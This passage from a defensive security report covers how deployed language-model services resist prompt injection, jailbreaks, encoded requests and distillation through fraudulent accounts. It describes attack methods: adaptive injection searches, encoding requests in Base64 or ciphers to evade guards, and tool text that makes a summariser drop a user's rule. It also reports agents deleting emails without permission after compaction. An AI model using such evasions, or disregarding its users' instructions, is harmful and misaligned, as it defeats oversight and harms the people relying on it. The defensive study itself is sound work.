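Kholkar and Ahuja then trained separate detectors for questions about films, shares and Python programming. In their own areas, these missed at most 0.15% of attacks and flagged at most 2.05% of harmless requests. They correctly judged only 79% of a different collection of harmless requests containing suspicious words, compared with 87% for InjecGuard, an existing detector. A company with a narrow assistant can therefore gain much from training a detector on its own subject, but cannot count on the same accuracy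 elsewhere. The figures do not apply directly to DataFilter or PromptLocate, because the tests covered single user messages and counted rejections, not lost sentences.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, which the testers wrote without looking at how the defence responded. Defenders often try to imitate an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the text until the attack works. Jia and colleagues devised eight attacks against particular steps of PromptLocate, for instance by scattering full stops through the injection or putting its data before its command. After the text that PromptLocate identified was removed, at most 9% of these attacks succeeded. But this test assumes that the service has already recognised the document as suspicious, so an attacker who deceives the initial detector avoids PromptLocate altogether.

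Wang and colleagues' experiments show how misleading a defender's own test attacks can be. They first wrote injections that addressed DataFilter directly and asked it to pass the malicious sentence through, but none worked on AgentDojo. They also report that an automated search succeeded 83% of the time. In this search, a powerful language model with full knowledge of the defence repeatedly rewrites the injection and keeps the most promising versions.

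The table compares defences on AgentDojo. The second and third columns are for GPT-4o, and the last comes from the separate automated test. PromptArmor prompts a language model to quote any injection it finds, then deletes the quoted passage.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Success of the best fixed attack | Success of the automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.5% | 100% |
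| Delimiters | 77.3% | 32.1% | 99% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 82.5% | 21.8% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (newer version) | 71.1% | 35.7% | 94% |
| PromptArmor | 72.2% | 2.5% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 1.2% | 83% |

DataFilter and PromptArmor stop almost all fixed attacks, but the search defeats every defence most of the time. Many of its successful injections were disguised as necessary steps in the user's task, which made them hard for a filter to distinguish from real steps. According to Wang and colleagues, this kind of attack had already broken all existing defences in an evaluation that Nasr and colleagues published in October 2025.

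Wang and colleagues call the search an unrealistic but useful worst case. The thief who emails the employee does not normally see how her assistant reacts, so he cannot improve his text one attempt at a time. But if the assistant is available to the public, he can open his own account and practice by sending himself emails. This uses his own quota, and the service can detect his failed attempts, so rate limits and lockouts can slow him down, though they would not stop the finished email.

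### What segmentation can do against a jailbreak

In a jailbreak, the user writes both the request and the trick, so separating the user's text from other people's does not help. If the operator labelled the user's whole message as data, the model would also have to ignore the user's legitimate questions. The DefensiveTokens paper excludes jailbreaks from the attacks its method can prevent.

Segmentation can help if the text that gets around the model's refusal is separate from the forbidden request. Some jailbreaks add a meaningless-looking string to a plainly worded request. If the service removes the string, the model will probably refuse what remains. Other jailbreaks reword the request itself, which leaves no separate part to remove. Jia and colleagues inserted 100 prompts of each kind into ordinary documents, and the passages PromptLocate found closely matched the inserted ones, with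 average word-overlap scores of at least 0.95 out of 1. This test is easier than the real problem because a user can send a jailbreak with no ordinary text around it.

A message can also start with a suitable question and then switch to a forbidden one, as many of the attacks in *CAPTURE* do. The service could answer the suitable question and refuse the rest, which would be better for honest users than rejecting the whole message. But it should check the complete message as well as each piece. Otherwise a user could spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking pieces, much as the attacker did with the three reviews. The user can also move the boundaries between pieces in the next attempt.

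## Evidence on shortening the conversation the model sees

When a filter checks one message, the model still sees the rest of the conversation. Earlier turns can prepare the model for a forbidden request, and an injection the filter missed at turn 3 can still influence the answer at turn 10. A context limit removes old text by age, whether or not anyone has recognised it as hostile.

### Ways to limit the context

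With a sliding window, the application sends the model the operator's fixed instructions and the newest turns, and drops the oldest turn whenever a new one arrives. Many applications need this anyway because, as Microsoft points out in a guide for app developers, a long conversation would otherwise exceed the number of tokens the model accepts.

The application can instead replace old turns with a summary, which developers call compaction. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), programming agents usually do this when the context window is 90% to 95% full, and the agent's own model normally writes the summary. *RECAP* (2026) describes a mixed version that keeps the original task, the summary and the agent's last step in full.

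A limit on the length of a single input prevents a user from pasting a long invented conversation into one message, which a cap on turns would not prevent. Anil and colleagues showed in 2024 that many invented dialogues in one long input could weaken a model's safety instructions, according to *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026).

Finally, the service can end the conversation after a set number of turns and make the user start again with an empty context. The user then knows that the model no longer has the earlier messages, whereas with a sliding window or a summary she may not notice that part of the conversation is missing.

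### Refusals in long contexts

Length alone changes how often models refuse, but not always in the same direction. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests for agents. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without filler and about 40% with the most filler. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without filler. With filler, its refusal rate fell to about 10% according to the abstract, but by half according to the body of the paper. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length.

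Grok 4 Fast's falling refusal rate did not make it more dangerous in this test, because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. Random filler is very different from a real conversation, so the experiment mainly shows that a refusal rate measured on short prompts may not hold for long ones.

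Fixed instructions can also lose their effect while still in the context window. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a written safety instruction defended well against four known jailbreaks when the context was short. The protection weakened as the testers added text, and eventually the model did worse with the instruction than without it. Keeping the instructions in context may therefore help an operator little if the conversation is allowed to grow.

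*Automating Deception* (2025) compared attacks with and without the conversation that preceded the request. For requests about illegal activities, including the history raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o Mini from 0.70% to 33.50%. It raised the rate by only one percentage point for Claude 3 Haiku, and nearly every attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash failed even with the history. For some GPT models, the history made attacks seeking offensive content less successful. Removing the history would therefore have greatly reduced the success of illegal-activity attacks on GPT-4o Mini but made little difference for Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may behave differently.

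It is also unclear how many turns an operator should allow. In *SafeDialBench* (2025), safety scores stayed stable for three or four turns and then fell sharply. *PAST2HARM* (2026) suggests resetting the context after five turns, but does not test this. A five-turn window would have removed nothing from the attacks in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026), which had at most five turns. On average, about half of the attacker's queries were enough to get equally far.

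We found no controlled test of a context limit as a defence from the period this report covers. Such a test would run the same attacks against the same service with and without the limit, let the attackers adapt to it, and measure how much worse the service becomes for ordinary users. Wei and colleagues removed earlier queries to learn how much of an attack was necessary, and *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) cut dialogues to their last one or two scenes for a similar purpose. Neither experiment measured how a limit would affect a service and its customers.

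### Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat

The largest public case of a turn cap began as a response to strange behaviour, not to jailbreaks. In February 2023, Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine, to a limited group of testers without restricting the length of conversations. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot insulted some testers or told them it loved them. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* associated these problems with sessions of 15 or more questions. It gave two causes: long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

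On 17 February, Microsoft limited Bing Chat users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the context. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft justified the figure with usage data showing that the vast majority of testers found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A spokesperson later said that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*).

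The new limit of five turns allows ten messages, so the 10% of sessions with 15 or more messages all exceeded it. The figure for conversations of 50 messages does not count people who needed six or eight turns. These numbers therefore do not show that the cap did users little harm.

The cap drew a backlash on social media, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Some users argued that the chatbot's oddities had made it interesting. Four days after introducing the cap, Microsoft acknowledged that many testers wanted longer chats back, to search more effectively and interact better with the chatbot. It also said only "a handful of cases" had prompted the restriction. It raised the limits slightly and soon added a turn counter so users could see when a reset was coming.

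The table shows the main steps. The later figures come from gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023), Digital Trends, Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
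| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| By 26 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft relaxed the cap while it worked on the causes. In late February it began tagging parts of the context to help the model better distinguish the user's words, its own replies and search results. gHacks reported that Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing's web services, called this a precondition for longer sessions. The tags resemble the marking of untrusted text in the previous section, although Microsoft used them to reduce confusion. By September, Parakhin wrote that nobody reached 30 turns and that the cap served mostly to slow down bots, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

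Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* predicted that users would find it much harder to get around the chatbot's safeguards in five turns, but cited no test. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists the cap on turns under "Limiting conversational drift" and says it was introduced because of repetitive, unhelpful or off-tone replies. Its listed measures against misuse are classifiers, instructions to the model and account checks. None of these announcements compares the rate of bad replies before and after the cap, and Microsoft was also changing other parts of the service at the time.

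### A 20-turn conversation with a five-turn window

Suppose a customer is planning a move with an assistant that can search the web and send mail. At each turn, the model receives only the operator's instructions, the current turn and the previous four turns. At turn 20, it no longer receives the first 15.

| Turn | What happened | Last turn in view | What can go wrong later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The customer tells the assistant to send nothing without his approval | 6 | The assistant sends a message by itself |
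| 4 | He says he wants to read his former partner's mail in secret, and the model refuses | 8 | At turn 20 he asks how to recover an email account, which looks like an ordinary question |
| 6 | He chooses a moving date | 10 | The assistant asks again or invents a date |
| 9 | A web page brings in a hidden instruction | 13 | Nothing, unless the model has repeated it |
| 11 | He corrects a wrong price | 15 | The assistant uses the wrong price again |

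Only the loss of turn 9 clearly helps security, but it may not if the model repeats the hidden instruction in its answer at turn 13, because the model would then see the instruction until turn 17. A summary could preserve it for longer.

The window saves computation. If each turn takes 400 tokens and the fixed instructions take 1,000, the model processes about 104,000 tokens over the 20 turns with the full history and 56,000 with the window. But the operator would need a 19-turn window to keep turn 2 in view until the end, and that would remove almost nothing.

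Forcing a new session after every fifth turn would remove more context at each reset than the sliding window, because at turn 6 the model would see only turn 6, while the sliding window would still contain turn 2. But the service would have told the customer that his instruction was gone, so he could repeat it at the start of each session. An attacker could also paste in useful parts of the old conversation.

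### What summaries leave out

A summary can retain something from every turn, but the model that writes it has to select what to keep. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions like the customer's are preserved. They added an instruction to the first user message of conversations about 100,000 tokens long, then shortened each conversation. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved none of the instructions, as the worked example would suggest. On average, the methods they evaluated preserved 17%. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer conversations, preserved between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of conversation.

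They also asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before the application summarised the conversation. After the summary, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after the summary, the agent still disobeyed in 13 sessions, so preserving a rule does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

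Where a rule is stored strongly affects whether a model still follows it after the conversation is summarised. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) placed the same rules in different parts of the context and then summarised the history. Rules in the system message, which the application kept unchanged, lost none of their effect, but violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rules came from a user's standing instruction. Across seven models and nine tasks, summarising raised the violation rate from zero to 30%. It weakened company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, far more than prohibitions the models had learned in training. Chen used very short summaries, and in a separate test violations fell from 28% to 7% as the summary limit rose from 15 words to 300.

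Summaries also give an attacker a new target. Chen found that text returned by a tool could lead the summarising model to leave out a legitimate rule. Because the attack works by removing that rule, the final context need not contain any instruction from the attacker.

Shortening the conversation often does less harm to performance on the task itself. Salle and colleagues ran agents on long programming and research tasks and varied when the agents summarised the conversation. For two models with context windows of a million tokens, the timing made no measurable difference. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers when it summarised at 160,000 tokens, but about 0.60 when it waited until 260,000 or more. They ran each setting only twice per task, so they could have missed small effects.

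The agents could recover much of what the summaries omitted by rereading their own files, but they could not recover rules that existed only in the conversation. On one benchmark, about one of three rules against cheating was missing after the first summary, and about two after the tenth. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An ordinary chatbot has no project files to reread, so it presumably loses more than these task scores indicate.

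Shortening the history can also improve the agent's work. Salle and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that clearing old tool results alone improved performance on an internal search test by 29%. But *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that if the summary compresses recent findings too heavily, the agent spends time and tokens rediscovering them. OpenAI's programming agent Codex displays a warning that repeated summaries can reduce accuracy, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026).

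An operator can avoid much of the loss by storing rules outside the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the application attached after summarising. The list retained more than 90% of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers, the share of answers that complied with the instructions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Chen reinserted the rules unchanged after each summary, which added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main experiment. He also reports cases where reinsertion alone fails.

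### Different views for the model and the monitor

A list of instructions would include the customer's request at turn 2 but not his remark about his former partner at turn 4. Removing some of the old conversation may make the model safer, but a monitor needs that text to interpret the question at turn 20. *THRD* (2026) found that more than 70% of multi-turn attacks passed a check of their first turn.

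The operator can give the model only the fixed instructions, the list of the user's constraints and the last five turns. The monitor keeps the longer record, as TurnGate does within a conversation, and checks the drafted answer against it. In the example, the monitor could withhold an answer about account recovery because of turn 4, while the hidden instruction from turn 9 stays out of the model's context.

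The monitor also needs to see a selected part of the conversation. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) proposes a detector with its own adjustable window, because a single turn does not show how an attack builds up and the whole history mixes the attack with harmless text. No experiment appears to have tested giving a model and its monitor separate views of the conversation in one system.

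The record would also have to continue across sessions. Otherwise the customer could hide turn 4 from the monitor by starting a new conversation, and a forced reset would also hide it.

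## Tests and proposals for handling encoded text

A monitor that keeps the whole conversation can still miss a request it cannot decode. Base64, for example, is a standard way to write data using letters, digits and a few symbols. It turns "Hello World" into "SGVsbG8gV29ybGQ=". A cipher replaces or rearranges letters according to a rule. Users can also invent a code by listing symbols and their meanings in the prompt. In each case, a filter may check only the visible characters, while the model decodes the request and acts on it. Researchers have repeatedly found that encoding a forbidden request can get it past both filters and a model's own refusals.

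### Why filters miss what models understand

Models' general training data contains plenty of encoded text, but their safety training consists mostly of ordinary language. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) explains that models may become more vulnerable the further a request is from the examples used in safety training. If the filter is a smaller model, it may also be unable to decode the text.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open guard models, which are language models trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. They encoded 100 harmful requests, and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, in 19 ways. Neither guard blocked more than 2% of the harmful requests in any genuine cipher. Of the general-purpose models underlying the guards, Llama 3.1 8B could not decode 12 of the 19 encodings, and Mistral 7B could not decode 14.

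A guard can also fail on text it can read. To look for such cases, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect harmful content from a guard's internal activity as it processed plain text, then applied the classifier to the guard's activity on encoded versions of other requests. When invisible characters separated the letters, the guards blocked most harmful requests, but in about 8% of cases for one guard and 7% for the other, the classifier detected harmful content and the guard labelled the request safe. Further safety training might correct such verdicts, but it would not help a guard that cannot decode the text. For genuine ciphers, the method could not show which kind of failure had occurred.

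Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 theoretical result by Fairoze and colleagues that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate hostile from harmless prompts in every case. An operator can still cover the common encodings with little computation, but should expect some encoded requests to get through.

### Decoding before the filter

The most direct response is to convert encoded text into ordinary language before the filter judges it. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, built such a system after working on a customer assistant for the toll-road operator Transurban. It processes each message as follows:

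1. The program tries to decode the message as Base64.
2. If that fails, it checks whether the message is in Zulu, a language that the underlying guard handles poorly, and translates it into English if so.
3. Otherwise, it tries the possible shifts of a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, until a language detector recognises English.
4. A version of the guard model LlamaGuard, with a small trained addition, labels the result as safe or unsafe.

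Yang and colleagues tested the system on 18,790 jailbreak prompts, made by applying ten methods, including Base64, Zulu and a Caesar cipher, to 1,879 harmful requests. The table shows how much decoding and the trained addition each contributed. The second number in the table is LlamaGuard's own result plus the reported improvement.

| Filter | Jailbreak prompts blocked |
|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 57.65% |
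| LlamaGuard with decoding | 76.23% |
| LlamaGuard with the trained addition | 91.67% |
| LlamaGuard with both | 92.09% |

Decoding raised the untrained guard's block rate by 18.58 percentage points. If all of this gain came from the three methods that the decoder handles, the block rate for those prompts rose by about 62 points. With the trained addition, however, decoding raised the guard's block rate by only 0.42 points. Presumably the guard could already flag most of the encoded prompts without a decoder, either because training enabled it to process their content or because it learned to recognize what they look like.

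This difference matters to ordinary users because a guard that reacts to appearance would also flag a programmer's harmless Base64. The test could not detect this problem because its 2,000 safe prompts were ordinary instructions from a public training set. Zhang and colleagues looked for this reaction in their two guards and found little evidence of it, but those guards did not have this addition.

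A decoder also has to find the encoded part of a message. The published algorithm for DecipherGuard tries to decode the whole message, so it may miss a Base64 string in the middle of an English sentence. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) searches for such strings, decodes them and adds the label "DECODED" before passing the text to a classifier. The classifier can then judge the decoded text together with the request around it, which matters because asking what an encoded command does is different from asking the assistant to run it.

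Searching for short encoded strings produces false matches. For example, the word "mail" is valid Base64, but it decodes to three bytes that do not form readable text. A program can avoid most of these errors by accepting a result only if it is readable. It should also repeat the decoding until nothing changes, up to a fixed number of rounds, because the decoded text may itself contain encoded text. Even then, the program handles only the encodings its developers anticipated, so it misses any code that the user invents in the prompt.

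### Decoding in isolation

A language model can follow an invented code, but the service then has to prevent it from acting on the message while decoding it. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, proposes separating the two steps and treating decoded text as new untrusted input. In a service, this could work as follows:

1. The application finds the encoded text, along with any table that explains it, and sends both to an isolated decoder.
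2. The decoder converts the text and does nothing else. It can be an ordinary program for standard formats, or a quarantined model for the rest.
3. The application records the result and submits it to the same checks as a new message from a user, or to stricter ones.
4. If the text passes, the main model may summarise or discuss it. Carrying out an instruction found in it requires separate permission.

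The main model should then receive the decoded text in place of the original. Otherwise a hostile message could cause the decoder to return a harmless sentence that passes the check, while the main model decodes the original correctly. Replacing the original is a problem for a programmer who wants to know why a particular string fails to decode, because the assistant needs the exact string to help her.

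Schwarz did not test this design and makes no claim about how well it works, but his experiments offer some evidence on whether models can decode a message without acting on it. He gave three commercial models a harmless sentence in Base64 and told them only to decode it. When the prompt presented the task as code analysis, all three decoded the sentence every time and none went further in 300 trials. When the prompt presented the same sentence differently, the models went beyond decoding in 8%, 24% and 35% of trials. An operator should therefore write the decoder's instructions and keep the user's wording out of them as far as possible.

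### Checking the answer

The service can also let the model read the encoded request and then check the model's output. If the answer is in plain language, an output filter can judge it without knowing how the user encoded the question. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by Xin and colleagues of services that filter both input and output, where at least one filter caught nearly every jailbreak tested. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a result does not show whether a filter responded to an attack's content or its form. A filter that relies on form may fail when an attacker changes the form of the attack.

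Users can also ask for an encoded answer, as the BSI guide warned. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) includes a prompt for a procedure to decode such answers. One model reads the user's request, states whether the answer is likely to need decoding, and writes instructions for decoding it, including any substitution table the user defined. A separate model, which has no tools and never sees the user's request, follows the instructions. The first model may not ask it to answer questions or perform other tasks. An operator using this procedure in a live service would have to hold back the answer until decoding finished and pay for at least one additional model run.

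A cheaper output check asks the model itself whether its answer is harmful. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) sets up this check alongside an input filter based on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after seeing the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Ciphertext usually scores much higher than ordinary prose. The paper sets the threshold at the highest perplexity found among legitimate requests to decrypt something, so the filter blocks none of the requests in that sample. The price of this leniency is that it also allows any hostile request that looks no stranger than the strangest legitimate one.

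### How many legitimate users a detector stops

How strict a detector can be depends on how rare attacks are. In an invented example, a service receives 100,000 requests containing encoded text, each from a different user, and 100 of those users are attackers. A detector that catches 90 of the attackers and has a false alarm rate of 2% also stops 1,998 of the 99,900 legitimate users, or about 22 for every attacker it catches.

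In general, if *q* is the share of hostile requests, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the number of legitimate users stopped for each attacker caught is

*f*(1 − *q*) / (*sq*)

| Rule | Legitimate users stopped | Attackers caught | Legitimate users per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all encoded text | 99,900 | 100 | 999 |
| 2% false alarms, catches 90% | 1,998 | 90 | 22 |
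| 2% false alarms, catches 100% | 1,998 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.2% false alarms, catches 90% | 200 | 90 | 2.2 |
| 2% false alarms, catches 90%, then a second check | 100 | 81 | 1.2 |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth improves the ratio tenfold, whereas catching every attacker hardly changes it. In the last row, a second check, which could be the isolated decoding described above, clears 95% of the false alarms but also 10% of the attackers. The service would run this check on the 2,088 flagged requests instead of all 100,000, and most of the legitimate users flagged would be delayed rather than refused.

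The people affected would include many who use encoded text routinely:

- Programmers paste in web pages with embedded images, access tokens and addresses in which "%20" stands for a space.
- Office workers upload saved emails, whose attachments are usually in Base64.
- Security analysts ask what a suspicious script would do.
- Teachers set exercises with simple ciphers, and students ask for help with them.

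*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs risky requests with harmless ones that look similar, such as a request to decode a greeting or a question about why web addresses contain "%20". The invisible characters in Zhang and colleagues' test also have ordinary uses. Persian spelling requires one, and another joins several emoji into a single picture, so a filter that deleted them all would damage legitimate text.

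Decoding text before filtering it helps the programmer, because the filter can then classify her file as harmless. But the analyst's script may look far more dangerous once decoded, since it is a real attack that someone else wrote. WildGuard, one of the guards that Zhang and colleagues tested, blocked 45 of the 100 harmless plain-text requests, which covered the same topics as the harmful ones, so the analyst's requests may also be blocked. A false alarm rate measured on everyday instructions would not reliably predict how often the filter refuses her.

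Some operators also encode text themselves. Hines and colleagues proposed a defence against prompt injection in which the application converts an outside document to Base64 before the model reads it. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025) reports that the model can still understand the document but is unlikely to follow instructions in it. The paper also warns that this method can greatly reduce performance on tasks such as mathematical questions. An operator who uses it should run filters before the conversion, because they can miss content in encoded text.

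### Limits on encoding and decoding

An operator could instead limit how many encoding or decoding operations an account may request. No one appears to have published a proposal for such a cap or a measurement of one, though some services may apply one without announcing it. Schwarz makes the closest proposal, suggesting that signs of cipher-solving should trigger stricter treatment and suspend any later request in the same conversation to execute something. This would restrict what can follow decoding but not limit the number of decoding requests, and he did not test it either.

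It is also unclear what the service would count. With all tools switched off, the three models in Schwarz's experiments decoded Base64 in 99% to 100% of trials and correctly applied a table of symbols from the prompt in 81% to 100%. Counting calls to a decoding tool would therefore miss most of the relevant decoding. The table compares this count with some alternatives. Its entries are inferred from how each count works, since nobody seems to have tested these counts.

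| What the service counts | What it misses | Who is likely to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to a decoding tool | Decoding by the model itself | Programmers |
| Messages with recognisable encoded text | Unfamiliar ciphers and invented codes | People who work with data files |
| Explicit requests to encode or decode | Messages that the model decodes unasked | Teachers and students |
| Decoded messages that fail a safety check | Anything the decoder or the check misses | Security analysts |

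Suppose the gateway used a separate token bucket to limit each user to ten encoded messages a day. A programmer tracing a fault in a data file might reach that limit in a morning. The limit would slow an attacker who is still searching for a working prompt, but an ordinary rate limit would do that too, without singling out people who work with encoded text.

A limit that counts only decoded messages that fail a safety check is easier to justify, because most programmers and students would rarely trigger it. But it amounts to a lockout based on flagged requests, so it has the weaknesses described earlier.

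## Usage limits and fraudulent accounts at commercial services

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cap ordinary use of their models, whereas caps on decoding are still hypothetical. The three companies publish detailed limits for customers who connect through an API, which lets the customer's own software send requests and receive answers. Outsiders can compare these limits with the traffic that attackers have reportedly sent, but cannot know how much more the attackers would have sent without the limits.

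### What the providers count

Anthropic's *Rate limits* page lists separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for each class of model. Anthropic uses a token bucket and may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request per second, so a short burst can trigger a refusal. It counts output tokens as the model produces them, and does not normally count cached input, which is text the service has stored because the customer sends it repeatedly.

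OpenAI's *Rate limits* page lists limits on requests and tokens per minute and per day, and separate limits for images and audio. Google resets its daily request quota for the Gemini models at midnight Pacific time. All three companies apply their limits to a whole organisation or project, so an attacker can't raise the limit by creating more keys within it.

Customers get higher limits as they spend more. Anthropic's standard tiers, Start, Build and Scale, allow up to $500, $1,000 and $200,000 of spending a month. An organisation on the Start tier can send Claude Opus 5 up to 1,000 requests and two million uncached input tokens a minute, and receive up to 400,000 output tokens a minute. It can request higher limits once it uses at least half of its current ones, according to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*. OpenAI raises a customer's tier automatically as its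 total credit purchases grow.

Google also considers the age of the account. In April 2026, it required $100 in payments and three days since the first payment for its second paid tier, and $1,000 and 30 days for its third. These conditions are less of an obstacle to an attacker than they seem, because the $100 buys usage he wanted anyway and a thousand accounts can all wait out the same 30 days. They mainly hinder someone who needs a lot of capacity from one new account quickly.

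### Security or capacity

The providers give several reasons for their limits, and most of them concern capacity or cost.

| Limit | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: rate and spending limits | Preventing misuse, managing capacity, sharing it fairly, avoiding accidental overspending |
| Anthropic: lower starting limits for new organisations | Preventing fraud and abuse |
| OpenAI: rate limits | Among other things, managing the total load on its servers |
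| Google: request and token limits | Fair use, protection against abuse, stable performance |
| Google: spending limits over ten minutes | Preventing unexpected charges |

The purposes of Google's request limits come from a copy of its documentation, Apidog's *Rate limits*. Google itself explains the spending limits.

Only Anthropic's starting limits have a purely protective purpose. Other providers may use "abuse" to mean little more than flooding the servers, and nothing in these documents suggests that any provider set its limits to hinder jailbreaks or copying. In 11 hours, a single account limited to 1,000 requests a minute could make the 660,000 queries that the UK AI Security Institute needed against Anthropic's classifiers, unless the provider banned the account first.

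### Bans, identity checks and restricted models

When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the associated accounts, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It may require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans those that fail the check.

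Determined operators get around both measures. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists covert access to its models. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. Lawfare describes intermediaries who make fake identity documents for customers in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell access. If the documents fail, the intermediaries travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the identity check in person. Identity checks make accounts more expensive, but because someone else can complete the check, passing it doesn't show who will use the account.

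Restricting access to a whole model is a stricter control. Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview to the general public, and has seen no attempts to distil them. This is encouraging but weak evidence that restricting access prevents distillation, since attackers may have found the public models good enough. Anthropic also argues that providers should offer advanced biological capabilities only to approved users, because a filter cannot detect whether a researcher redesigning a toxin intends to make a drug or a weapon. It says other developers have taken similar steps.

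Safeguards on one model can push attackers towards another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory also known as Z.ai, gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cyber capabilities and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. An operator that protects only its newest model may therefore find attackers switching to its older ones.

### How many requests each account made

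In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (requests with their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

A larger case followed in June. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, described a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic was attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added.

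The averages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, disclosed in February | 16 million | 24,000 | not given | 670 | unknown |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 | 860 |
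| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 56 | 6 |
| Zhipu, collecting Claude's reasoning | 770,000 | 273 | 10 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 270 | 13 |

The average account in the June case had 26 exchanges a day, or about one request an hour. A programmer working with an agent can exceed that daily total in a few minutes. The limit of 1,000 requests a minute would allow one account to send all 28.8 million requests in 20 days, if no other limit applied.

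The spending cap would stop that account much sooner. If each answer costs ten cents, an account on the Start tier would reach its monthly $500 cap after 5,000 exchanges, or in about six days at the pace of Alibaba's busiest day. But at that price, the average account in the June case would have spent only $115 in a month and a half, far below the cap.

Averages can hide a few very busy accounts. If a tenth of the accounts in the June case had made nine-tenths of the exchanges, those accounts would have averaged about 230 exchanges a day each, which is still unremarkable for a business customer.

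A cap low enough to hinder the campaign would restrict ordinary users first. At ten exchanges a day, the same campaign would have needed 64,000 accounts instead of 25,000, but an employee who wanted fifteen emails summarised before a meeting would also have reached the cap.

Usage limits may still help indirectly. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that distillers spread their requests over pools of accounts partly to avoid these limits. Every additional account needs a name, an email address and a means of payment, and these details can link it to the others.

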